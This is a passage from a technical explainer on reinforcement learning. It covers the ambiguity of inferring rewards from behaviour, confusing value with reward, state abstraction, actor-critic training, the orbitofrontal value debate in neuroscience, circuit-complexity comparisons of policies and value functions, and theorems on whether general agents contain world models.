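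The corridor agent's behaviour fits such a planner with a reward of zero. It also fits a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, if each step to the right has a reward of 1, and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, if each step to the right has a reward of −1. In general, reversing both the planner and the sign of the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so an agent that pursues the goal skilfully acts exactly like one that wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst action.

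Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the three pairs above contain little else, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity does not rule out the opposite reward either. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language and an artificial language could favour any pair. Observing the policy in more environments does not necessarily help, since a reversed planner can be reversed in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they want, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

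This problem arises when an observer asks what the agent itself is pursuing, because the agent may be like the corridor's fixed rule, which is in effect a planner that ignores reward. An observer who wants to know the task's reward function, and has been told that the policy is optimal for it, does not face this problem.

### How many bits a policy can carry

Ambiguity can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) applies this measure to the environment rather than the reward. The observer knows the reward function, which is a non-constant function of the state, but initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer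 exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

The proof starts from the mⁿ policies that are possible with m actions in each of n states. Given any two of them and an environment in which the first is optimal, we can swap the effects of their actions wherever the two differ. The second policy then has the same effects in the new environment as the first had in the original, so it is optimal there. Because the swap only relabels actions, it preserves volume in the space of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of that space.

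The shares must also not overlap. The difference between two policies' returns is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where the returns differ, so the difference is not zero everywhere. Ties therefore have probability zero. The optimal policy identifies one of mⁿ equal regions, and log mⁿ = n log m.

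With four states and two actions, there are 16 possible policies, so identifying one takes at most 4 bits. Specifying the environment completely takes 24 independent probabilities. The result holds for discounted, averaged and (with a minor condition) finite-horizon rewards, and for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. It covers only memoryless, exactly optimal policies in fully observable environments. A single policy that does well on a wide enough range of goals can reveal much more, including the transition probabilities.

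A matching limit for reward follows from the same count. Write R for the unknown reward function and Π for the policy. The information that the policy carries about the reward is

$$I(R;\Pi) = H(\Pi) - H(\Pi \mid R) \le H(\Pi) \le \log m^n = n \log m,$$

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify something. The first inequality holds because entropy cannot be negative here, and the second because mⁿ possibilities never need more than log mⁿ bits on average. This is true whatever the observer believed beforehand. It is only a ceiling. If the observer of the corridor thinks the prize is equally likely to be at either end and allows no other possibility, "always go right" carries 1 bit about the reward, not 4.

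If the observer knows neither the reward nor the environment, the policy may provide no information about the reward. For example, a policy of always going right is evidence about the reward only if the observer knows where going right leads. Under the symmetric prior, every policy is equally likely to be optimal for any non-constant reward function. If the observer's beliefs about the reward and the environment are also independent, seeing the policy doesn't change the probability of any such reward function.

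All these bits measure what a policy encodes, not what the agent represents. They are the same for the lookup table, the fixed rule and the reward planner. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form that information takes inside an agent.

### Mistaking value for reward

Engineers often train new agents on inferred reward functions, which makes some inference errors harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines one such error, which is confusing the reward of a state with its value. A state's value also includes the rewards of whatever it leads to. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them only for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them has made this error.

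Adding the value function itself to the reward can change the optimal policy, even though shaping the corridor with that function did not. Shaping adds a difference in value that cancels when the agent moves on, whereas adding value itself rewards the agent again at every visit. Suppose an engineer kept the prize and added a reward of 0.9 for each arrival in cell 3 and 1 for each arrival in cell 4. From cell 4, moving back and forth between those cells would be worth about 9.5, while entering the goal would still be worth 1.

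Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight mixture can be enough. Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. From the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the common state. The policy that maximizes average reward per step always tries to move on.

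Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The value of the intermediate state, relative to the common state, is about 18.6, because the goal is one step away. If the inferred reward is 90% true reward and 10% value, the intermediate state has an inferred reward of about 0.96, compared with a true reward of −1. An agent that stays there forever receives an inferred reward of 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.21 for completing the cycle. The optimal policy for the inferred reward is therefore to stay, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

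Such mixtures can arise from a common way of learning rewards, in which an algorithm finds rewards that explain people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. The algorithm assumes that people add up only the rewards within each piece, but they may also consider where the piece leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do consider this when comparing single moves from the same state, then with enough data the algorithm recovers the value function (up to a constant) instead of the reward. With longer pieces, it recovers a mixture of the two.

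They expect trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and high-value, low-reward states are easy to occupy. Their theorem on slight mixtures of reward and value covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact blend of the two.

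## Choosing well without estimating value

An engineer who infers rewards must distinguish reward from value, but an agent that only has to act may need neither. The corridor's fixed rule doesn't even depend on the agent's position. Research on state abstraction describes more generally what an agent can ignore while still acting optimally, and when ignoring it causes problems.

### What a policy can ignore

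A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent treats all the states in a group alike. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged the abstractions that earlier researchers had proposed into a hierarchy of five kinds. The same three researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The finest kind preserves the model of the environment by grouping states only if they have the same rewards and the same transitions between groups, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains. The coarsest kind groups any states that share an optimal action.

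Walsh and colleagues also describe how grouping states affects planning and learning. A planner treats each group as a single state and solves the Bellman equation over the groups. Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience by moving its estimate for the action just taken, after each step, towards r + γ max Q, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

| What states in a group must share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
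|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal Q-values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the top-rated actions are optimal |
| The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

A small grid world in the same paper illustrates the last three rows. Each state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Of the four actions, one only advances the colour and another only advances the counter. Advancing the counter always carries a penalty of 1, so an agent can ignore the counter and still keep every optimal Q-value. The penalty for advancing the colour depends on the current colour, but advancing it is never optimal, so an agent that needs only the best action and its value can ignore the colour too. An agent that needs only the best action, and not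 its value, can also ignore Y.

In the corridor, the first four kinds of abstraction merge no cells, because the value of the best action differs from cell to cell. The last kind merges all four cells into one group with the instruction "go right" and discards the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

This doesn't harm an agent that already has the rule, but one that still has to find it can go wrong. Suppose engineers add a reward of 0.12 for each step left from cells 2, 3 and 4. Going right is still the only optimal action in every cell. In cell 2, for example, going left is worth 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.7761, compared with 0.81 for going right. So the coarsest abstraction still merges all four cells.

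A planner that treats the merged cells as one state and weights them equally will choose left. It calculates that a step left earns 0.09 on average and leads back to the same state, so going left forever is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. It also calculates that a step right earns 0.25 on average and ends the episode a quarter of the time, so going right is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 0.77. In the real corridor, the planner soon reaches cell 1, where further steps left earn nothing.

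Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly among policies may still work with the coarsest groups. In this example, a tester could run "always left" and "always right" from each cell and compare the results. The average return is about 0.17 for "always left" and 0.86 for "always right", so the tester would keep "always right" without assigning a value to the merged state.

Exact abstractions are of limited use where no two situations are quite alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore study abstractions that group approximately equivalent states and give near-optimal behaviour.

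### Training an actor

Policy-gradient methods also search among policies directly, by repeatedly adjusting a policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected return. REINFORCE, which trained the corridor agent earlier, is the simplest of them. For each step t of an episode, it makes the adjustment

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

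Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and G_t and α are the return and the small constant from before. The gradient ∇ log π gives a direction for changing the parameters that makes the action more likely. For the corridor's logistic policy, it is 1 − p after a step right and −p after a step left, which gives the adjustments described earlier.

The case of a single decision shows why this works. The expected return is the sum of π(a)Q(a) over the actions, and its gradient is

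$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the agent takes, so the agent can estimate it by acting and recording what happens. The policy-gradient theorem extends the result to longer episodes, where G_t is a one-sample estimate of Q.

This procedure requires the policy to output action probabilities, not values, and the probabilities may reveal little about how good the actions are. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of four actions that lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A trained policy might give the four actions probabilities of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but its probabilities don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the fourth action is as good as the third. An agent that also earns a bonus for acting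 randomly, like the one Cao and colleagues analysed, would keep more of this information in its probabilities.

The learning algorithm still needs an estimate of value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling policy-gradient methods "value-free" because G_t is an estimate of Q. Replacing G_t with the immediate reward would generally produce a worse policy. In the original corridor, only the last step earns a reward, so the agent would learn to go right from cell 4 but keep choosing at random in the other three cells. Fox and Loewenstein call the estimates in REINFORCE "volatile" because the algorithm uses each one for a single update and does not store it for the policy to use.

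Many algorithms replace this passing estimate with a critic, which learns V while the policy, now called the actor, learns to act. In a common version, the critic's prediction error takes the place of G_t:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The error is positive if a step went better than the critic predicted from that state. Using this error fixes a weakness of REINFORCE, which strengthens leftward steps on any walk that eventually reaches the goal. Under a policy that goes left or right at random, the four cells have values of about 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712. A step right from cell 3 then has an error of 0.9 × 0.712 − 0.472, or about 0.17, and a step left has an error of about −0.17. The actor can also learn after each step instead of waiting for the episode to end.

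Subtracting V(s) does not change the average direction of the updates. Its average contribution is V(s) times the sum of π(a)∇ log π(a) over all actions. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is 0 because the total is always 1.

The critic affects only how θ changes during training. The actor chooses actions without it, so engineers can discard it after training. To train the actor further, they would need the critic or some other estimate of return.

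### Shared layers

In neural networks, the actor and critic are often less separate. They may share their early layers and have separate output layers, called heads. This saves computation, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's errors dominate training, the shared layers may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Deleting the critic's head leaves the shared layers in the actor, along with any information about value they acquired.

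*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates value, need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for each correct action. An ideal critic needs a separate state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left. The critic's states do not distinguish good parts from defective ones, so an actor that relied on them could do no better than reject everything.

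Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, with the actor-critic algorithm PPO. Giving the actor and critic separate networks made each more specialised, but surprisingly, the separate actor's internal states carried 37% more information about value than the shared layers had.

The two networks still interacted, because the critic's estimates guided the actor's updates. The critic may have steered the agent towards situations where the screen contained more information about value. The researchers also considered whether the actor had learned from the critic how to extract value, but this is less likely because the fraction of the available information that it extracted had hardly changed. An actor's internal states can therefore correlate with value simply because its input does.

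### Economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about animals, centred on the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording single neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. They used each monkey's choices to work out how much it valued each juice, then looked for neurons whose activity varied with that value.

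*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises this line of research. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices offered, "chosen juice" cells track which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells track how much the picked option is worth. Since these groups cover the input and output of a choice, supporters regard them as the building blocks of a decision circuit. They also point out that random fluctuations in the neurons' activity correlate with variation in the monkeys' choices.

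"Economic value" in this debate means a single item's worth on a common scale that also covers food, water, money and effort. Hayden and Niv note that it corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning, not to V. The distinction matters little in a one-off choice between juices, because no later rewards depend on the choice. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute economic value when necessary, but doubt that it normally chooses by doing so.

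One of Hayden and Niv's objections is based on recordings from 1999, in which neurons responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly to the same juice when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign of relative preference, which would be a result of comparing the options and so could not be the input to the comparison. They acknowledge that other studies found more stable responses.

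Defenders of economic value also offer another explanation, that neurons adjust to the range of amounts available. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of offer value cells rises linearly with the value on offer, and rises more steeply when the range is narrower. Changing the range would therefore bias the animal's choices unless later stages of the circuit corrected for it. The researchers found that preferences stayed the same, and concluded that the circuit does correct for it. This finding counters the claim that a changing signal cannot carry economic value, but it does not rule out a code for preference.

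Another objection is that neurons may register which item is on offer instead of its worth. Experiments typically use only a few options, so if neurons respond to which of three juices is on offer, some will by chance fire most for the best and least for the worst, while others will do the reverse. Researchers find both patterns, and most neurons in the area show no relationship with value. The same objection applies to a 2016 experiment in which a classifier identified, from monkeys' neural activity, which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, was on offer.

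Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If two pictures that each signal a 0.1 ml reward appear together for the first time, a neuron that tracks economic value should respond as it does to a different picture that signals 0.2 ml, while a neuron that tracks identity would not be expected to. In 2021 they knew of no study that had tried this.

Supporters also rely on interventions, which can show whether an animal uses the activity. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrically stimulating the area linked offer values causally to choices. Disabling the area has had less consistent effects, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* acknowledges. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports one negative result.

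Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals do not need orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices whose outcomes they have already experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of the task. The negative results do not rule out that other brain regions represent economic value, since several carry similar signals. Stimulation shows that the activity affects choice, but stimulating a code for preference or identity could also change choices.

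### Learning choices directly

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn policies directly, much as an actor does. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposes this as a minimal model of operant behaviour, which is behaviour that animals learn from its consequences.

Some evidence comes from experiments in which people saw the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Li and Daw found in 2011 that people's choices, and learning signals deep in their brains, fitted a process that updates the two options in opposite directions. This makes sense for a policy, because making one option more likely makes the other less likely. A learner that tracked each option's expected payoff would instead update each option according to its own outcome.

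In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. If the worse winning option pays 1 point a quarter of the time and the better losing option costs 1 point a quarter of the time, their expected payoffs are 0.25 and −0.25. Yet when people later chose between two such options, they tended to take the one that could only lose. Hayden and Niv explain that people had learned to favour that option over its original partner and to avoid the winning option. However, a learner that stored each payoff relative to the average for its pair would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence that people don't store absolute values than that they don't estimate value at all.

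*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares the two kinds of learning more directly, by fitting a model of each to the behaviour of nine mice as they learned to collect rewards. A policy learner of the REINFORCE type fitted significantly better than a value learner with the same number of adjustable parameters. This supports direct policy learning in this task, but only against one particular value model.

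Fox and Loewenstein reply that switching to policy learning cannot remove value from an account of behaviour, since the learner still has to evaluate how successful its actions were. They suspect this has been overlooked because experiments commonly use one-step choices, where reward and value are the same. They also dispute that policy learning is simpler. It may need fewer adjustable parameters, but a REINFORCE learner has to store a whole episode before it can update, whereas a value learner can update after each step and then discard it.

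They would rather researchers test the assumptions that both kinds of model share, such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk. The Bellman equation depends on these assumptions, and some evidence suggests that animals violate them. If they do, value in the standard sense may not be defined for an animal's problem, and researchers would first have to work out what quantity to look for in its brain.

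## Environments too large to memorise

An agent can easily act well in a four-cell corridor without estimating return, because the whole policy fits in a small table or a single rule. Most environments of practical interest are far too large for a table, so it can seem that an agent acting nearly optimally in one of them must be computing expected return.

### The argument from size

The rules of an environment with 100 yes-or-no variables might fit on a page, but the variables can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) ways, and a policy stored as a table needs an entry for each. The agent must therefore store its policy in a shorter form, which is possible only if the best actions follow a pattern. So the policy has to exploit some structure in the environment. The argument's conclusion is that this structure must be expected return.

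The earlier steps are sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because many other patterns can link states to actions. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the simplest example, a policy of always taking the same action. Written as a table, this policy is enormous if there are many state variables, but it takes very little space in a more compact notation. The corridor's fixed rule, "always go right", is such a policy. Adding 100 lamps that switch on and off at random and affect nothing would raise the number of states from 4 to 4 × 2¹⁰⁰, but the same rule would still be optimal.

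To save the argument, someone would have to show that computing return is the only computationally feasible way to find the best action. Complexity theory provides a way to test this.

### Circuit size and depth

A Boolean circuit takes in bits (0s and 1s) and passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of inputs and gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size is roughly the amount of hardware, and depth is roughly how long the computation takes if gates can work in parallel.

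Some functions need very little depth. A single AND gate with 1,000 inputs can check whether 1,000 bits are all 1. Checking whether the number of 1s is odd, a function called parity, is harder. A circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits and more for longer inputs. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that no circuit of polynomial size can compute parity if its depth must stay fixed as the input grows. Polynomial size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³, whereas exponential size grows more like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

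Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, use these measures to compare an environment's model (here both its transitions and its rewards) with its optimal policy and optimal value function. They call the difficulty of computing each one its "representation complexity". This doesn't depend on whether an agent represents the function in the sense defined earlier. Their results also apply to neural networks with a fixed number of layers, which have a similar limit on depth.

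### A simple model with a hard policy

Feng and Zhong's first class of environments uses 3-SAT, a well-known problem in logic. The agent sees a formula made of clauses, each of which lists three conditions and is true if at least one of them holds. An example with three variables is

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, making x true and the other two false works.

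The agent's first move is either to give up, which earns 0.5 at the end of the episode, or to play. If it plays, it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The best first move is therefore to play if the formula is satisfiable and to give up otherwise.

The model is easy to compute with a circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth, because each move changes one variable and a counter, and checking a finished assignment means evaluating each clause once. But Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy and computing the optimal value function are both NP-complete. NP problems are those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of them. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every NP problem, and most researchers believe that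 no such method exists.

In this environment, an observer who knows the rules can infer the optimal return from an optimal agent's first move, since playing means the return is 1 and giving up means it is 0.5. The policy therefore encodes that return. But the agent could choose correctly by working out only whether the formula is satisfiable. If giving up earned 0.4 instead, the optimal return for an unsatisfiable formula would change, but the formula would still be unsatisfiable and giving up would still be the best move.

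Feng and Zhong prove that, when the number of actions is not too large, the value function, which gives expected return, is never substantially easier to compute than the policy. Adding gates that compare Q-values turns a circuit for the Q-values into a circuit for the policy. Saving space is therefore not a reason to prefer a value function to a policy. A trained policy might still compute value estimates, since the smallest circuit for the policy might include them and training does not necessarily find the smallest circuit.

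### A simple policy with a hard value function

In the second class of environments, only the value function is hard to compute. The agent sees a diagram of a circuit whose gates have not yet been evaluated. Each action selects a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's output if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final gate outputs 1.

An optimal agent can repeatedly select the lowest-numbered gate that is ready for evaluation, without needing to know in advance whether it will succeed. If the final gate should evaluate to 1, this procedure reaches that result. If it should evaluate to 0, every policy earns 0, so this one is still optimal.

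Predicting the return, however, requires computing the circuit's output. This problem is P-complete. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, but researchers widely believe that splitting the work among many processors cannot make it very fast. Under a standard assumption, a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute the model and the optimal policy but not the optimal value function.

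The proof treats the total reward as either 0 or 1. But under the definition, the agent receives a reward at every step after the final gate comes out as 1, so it could sometimes collect more reward by skipping gates that don't affect the output. Giving the reward only on the last step would fix this.

A similar change to the corridor shows the same gap. Suppose a screen displays a long circuit, different in each episode, and the prize at the goal is 2 if the circuit outputs 1 and 1 if it outputs 0. From cell 1, the optimal return is 0.729 × 2 = 1.458 or 0.729 × 1 = 0.729. An agent has to evaluate the circuit to know which return is correct, but it can act optimally by ignoring the screen and going right. Even a Q-maximiser could act optimally with the wrong Q-values, for example by assuming the prize is always 1.

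The circuit starts to matter if there is a second exit to the left of cell 1 with a prize of 1.2. Going left from cell 1 then gives a return above 0.729 but below 1.458, so the best direction depends on the circuit's output, which makes the hard computation necessary. Even so, the agent needs only the output bit and a rule for which way to go in each cell.

### Q-functions and simulated robots

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the complexity of representing models and Q-functions. In its introductory example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns 1 at every step that the string is all 0s. Flipping two bits never changes the parity of the string (whether its number of 1s is odd or even), so the agent can reach the reward only if that number starts even. Computing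 the optimal value function therefore requires computing parity, which no circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth can do. Yet an agent can act optimally by flipping two 1s whenever there are at least two, and otherwise selecting the same bit twice, which changes nothing.

Zhu and colleagues' main result covers a broader class of environments, in which a counter moves through the positions of a string and the agent can flip the bit at the current position. The agent earns 1 per step once the counter has reached the last position and the string matches a target. For a string of seven bits, an episode lasts 15 steps. Moving the counter to the end takes seven steps and each flip takes one more, so if three bits are wrong, the agent needs ten steps to reach the rewarded state and earns 5 in total. Computing this value requires counting the wrong bits, which circuits of polynomial size and fixed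 depth also cannot do. The policy in their proof only checks whether the current bit matches the target.

The gap in these environments is smaller than it may sound. Feng and Zhong point out that an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers can do this kind of counting, so it could also compute the value function. They designed their own environments to produce a larger gap.

Both teams also ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments, including one with a four-legged "ant" and one where the agent must balance a pole. They then trained small networks to predict the next state, the reward and the Q-values in situations the agents encountered. The relative errors were much larger for the Q-values in all five environments. This held when they varied the networks' size and when they replaced the learned Q-values with averages of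 sampled returns.

Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison in four environments. Prediction errors were largest for the Q-values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards. These experiments covered only a few robot tasks and used trained agents as stand-ins for optimal ones. They show that small networks copy a policy more accurately than its Q-values, but they don't show that the trained agents lacked internal estimates of return.

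The order can also change. Feng and Zhong give the example of an environment with complicated transitions and no rewards, where the model is hard to represent but any policy is optimal and every value is 0. An agent therefore does not need to model an environment just because it is complex.

### Environments with no compact policy

In the 3-SAT environments, the formula is part of the state, so a single policy has to handle every formula. If the formula were always the same, the agent could store one satisfying assignment, or the instruction to give up, and act optimally from the start of each episode. Finding the assignment might take a very long time, but storing it takes only one bit per variable. Liberatore gives the halting problem as an extreme example, since no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, but the answer for each program is a single bit.

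Some environments have no compact optimal policy. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proved this, under a standard assumption, for environments with very simple descriptions. In these environments, the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few variables from the previous step, and the reward depends on a single variable.

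The proof uses a game between Arthur, who can toss coins and do a limited amount of computation, and Merlin, whose computing power is unlimited. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. If the answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that succeeds, and if it is no, Arthur almost always rejects the claim. Such a game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

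Allender and colleagues turn the game into an environment in which the state is everything in Arthur's working memory, the agent plays Merlin, and the agent receives a reward when Arthur accepts. Suppose a small circuit could play Merlin reasonably well. Someone could connect it to Arthur's procedure, run the game many times and answer yes if Arthur ever accepted. The combination would be a small circuit that solves the original problem. But complexity theorists widely believe that some PSPACE problems have no such circuits, in which case no small circuit can play Merlin reasonably well.

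The result also covers policies that are far from optimal. No polynomial-size circuit can guarantee even 1/n² of the best possible reward, or any other fraction that shrinks polynomially as n grows. Liberatore reached a similar conclusion about optimal policies using different methods and a different assumption.

The same limit applies to return estimates. A compact circuit for the optimal Q-values would give a compact policy, so no such circuit exists.

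### Searching at decision time

An agent without a compact policy can still search for a good action when it needs one. A circuit uses each gate once per decision, but a program can repeat the same few instructions millions of times, so a short program can do work that would require an enormous circuit.

In the 3-SAT environment, for example, a program can try every assignment before making its first move. With 20 variables there are about a million assignments, so a program that checks a million per second takes about a second. With 50 variables, it would take about 36 years. Better methods skip many of the assignments, but no known method is fast for every formula.

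Search also works in principle in Allender and colleagues' environments. A program that explores one line of play at a time, reusing its memory for the next, can find Merlin's best move with modest memory, although the time it needs may grow exponentially.

A search program also needs to rank the outcomes it finds so that it can choose between actions. This is the strongest point in favour of the argument from size, but the ranking need not use reward. In the 3-SAT environment, the program only has to rank satisfying the formula above giving up, and giving up above failing. It can do this without the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0, just as the lamp planner could work from the lengths of routes alone.

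When outcomes depend on chance, knowing their order is not always enough to choose the best action. Suppose an agent can take a certain prize or toss a fair coin for a prize of 2 or nothing. The toss is worth 1 on average, so the agent should toss if the certain prize is 0.9 and decline if it is 1.1. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

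The numbers can still be in other units, such as money or the probability of winning, but to rank every possible gamble correctly, they must equal the reward multiplied by a positive constant, possibly with another constant added. An agent that plays Merlin by searching for the reply most likely to make Arthur accept ranks replies by a quantity proportional to expected reward. That quantity is a return estimate by the definition used here, even if the programmer calls it something else.

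Search programs often have to stop before they reach an outcome, as in chess, where they can't follow every line to the end of the game. They then have to judge unfinished lines. They can do this by estimating return, but a cruder score is enough if it ranks a best action first.

### New states and new tasks

In a large environment, an agent will keep encountering states that it never saw in training. If the task stays the same, it can handle them well without knowing what it is trying to achieve, as long as it has a rule that continues to pick good actions. Selecting the lowest-numbered ready gate works on new circuits, and "always go right" works whatever circuit the corridor's screen displays. The rule does have to be the right one, though. When engineers added two cells to the original corridor, the fixed rule still reached the goal, but the lookup table and the lamp planner did not.

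Suppose the designers of the corridor with the screen replace its prizes of 1 and 2 with penalties of the same size. Going right is now the worst policy, but the cells and circuits look the same as before. No policy whose only inputs are the cell and the screen can act optimally both before and after the change, however well it handles unfamiliar circuits.

The agent needs information about the new task and a way to turn that information into different actions. Engineers may only have to replace the ranking in a search program, but an agent that follows a fixed rule needs a new rule or retraining, unless its policy receives the goal as part of its input.

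## Agents that must handle many goals

A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the goal as part of its input, so the same policy can walk to cell 1 or cell 4, whichever is requested, without retraining. The corridor example showed that an agent can do well at a single task with very little internal structure. Doing well at many tasks in the same environment is harder, and several recent theorems establish what an agent must have learned to do so.

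The idea that good control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The theorem is weaker than that title suggests, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But the fixed rule "always go right" also assigns an action to each state, so by this standard it could be a model of the corridor.

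The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a more specific claim about linear control systems. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a lasting disturbance, even when other properties of the system drift, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a cruise control that holds its speed on a steady slope needs a component that adds up past errors, because only such a component still produces output once the error is zero. However, the result applies only to exact regulation in a special class of systems, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

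### Working out a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind study a Markov decision process without a reward function. The agent sees the state, follows a deterministic policy and can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth n is the number of goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, as in the example of a robot that must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

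The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, regardless of how it was built or trained. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to depth n. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

Goals with alternatives allow an observer to recover the transition probabilities. Suppose engineers wall up the corridor's exit, so that the agent can walk back and forth for ever, and make the floor of cell 2 slippery. Pressing right there now moves the agent to cell 3 with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the agent, which is standing in cell 4, a choice of two ways to succeed:

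- press left now, and then have at most k of the first ten presses of right in cell 2 succeed
- press right now, and then have more than k of them succeed

The agent can always return to cell 2 for another attempt, and its skill doesn't affect how many attempts succeed. Its only real decision is the first press, which commits it to one side of a bet.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
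|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

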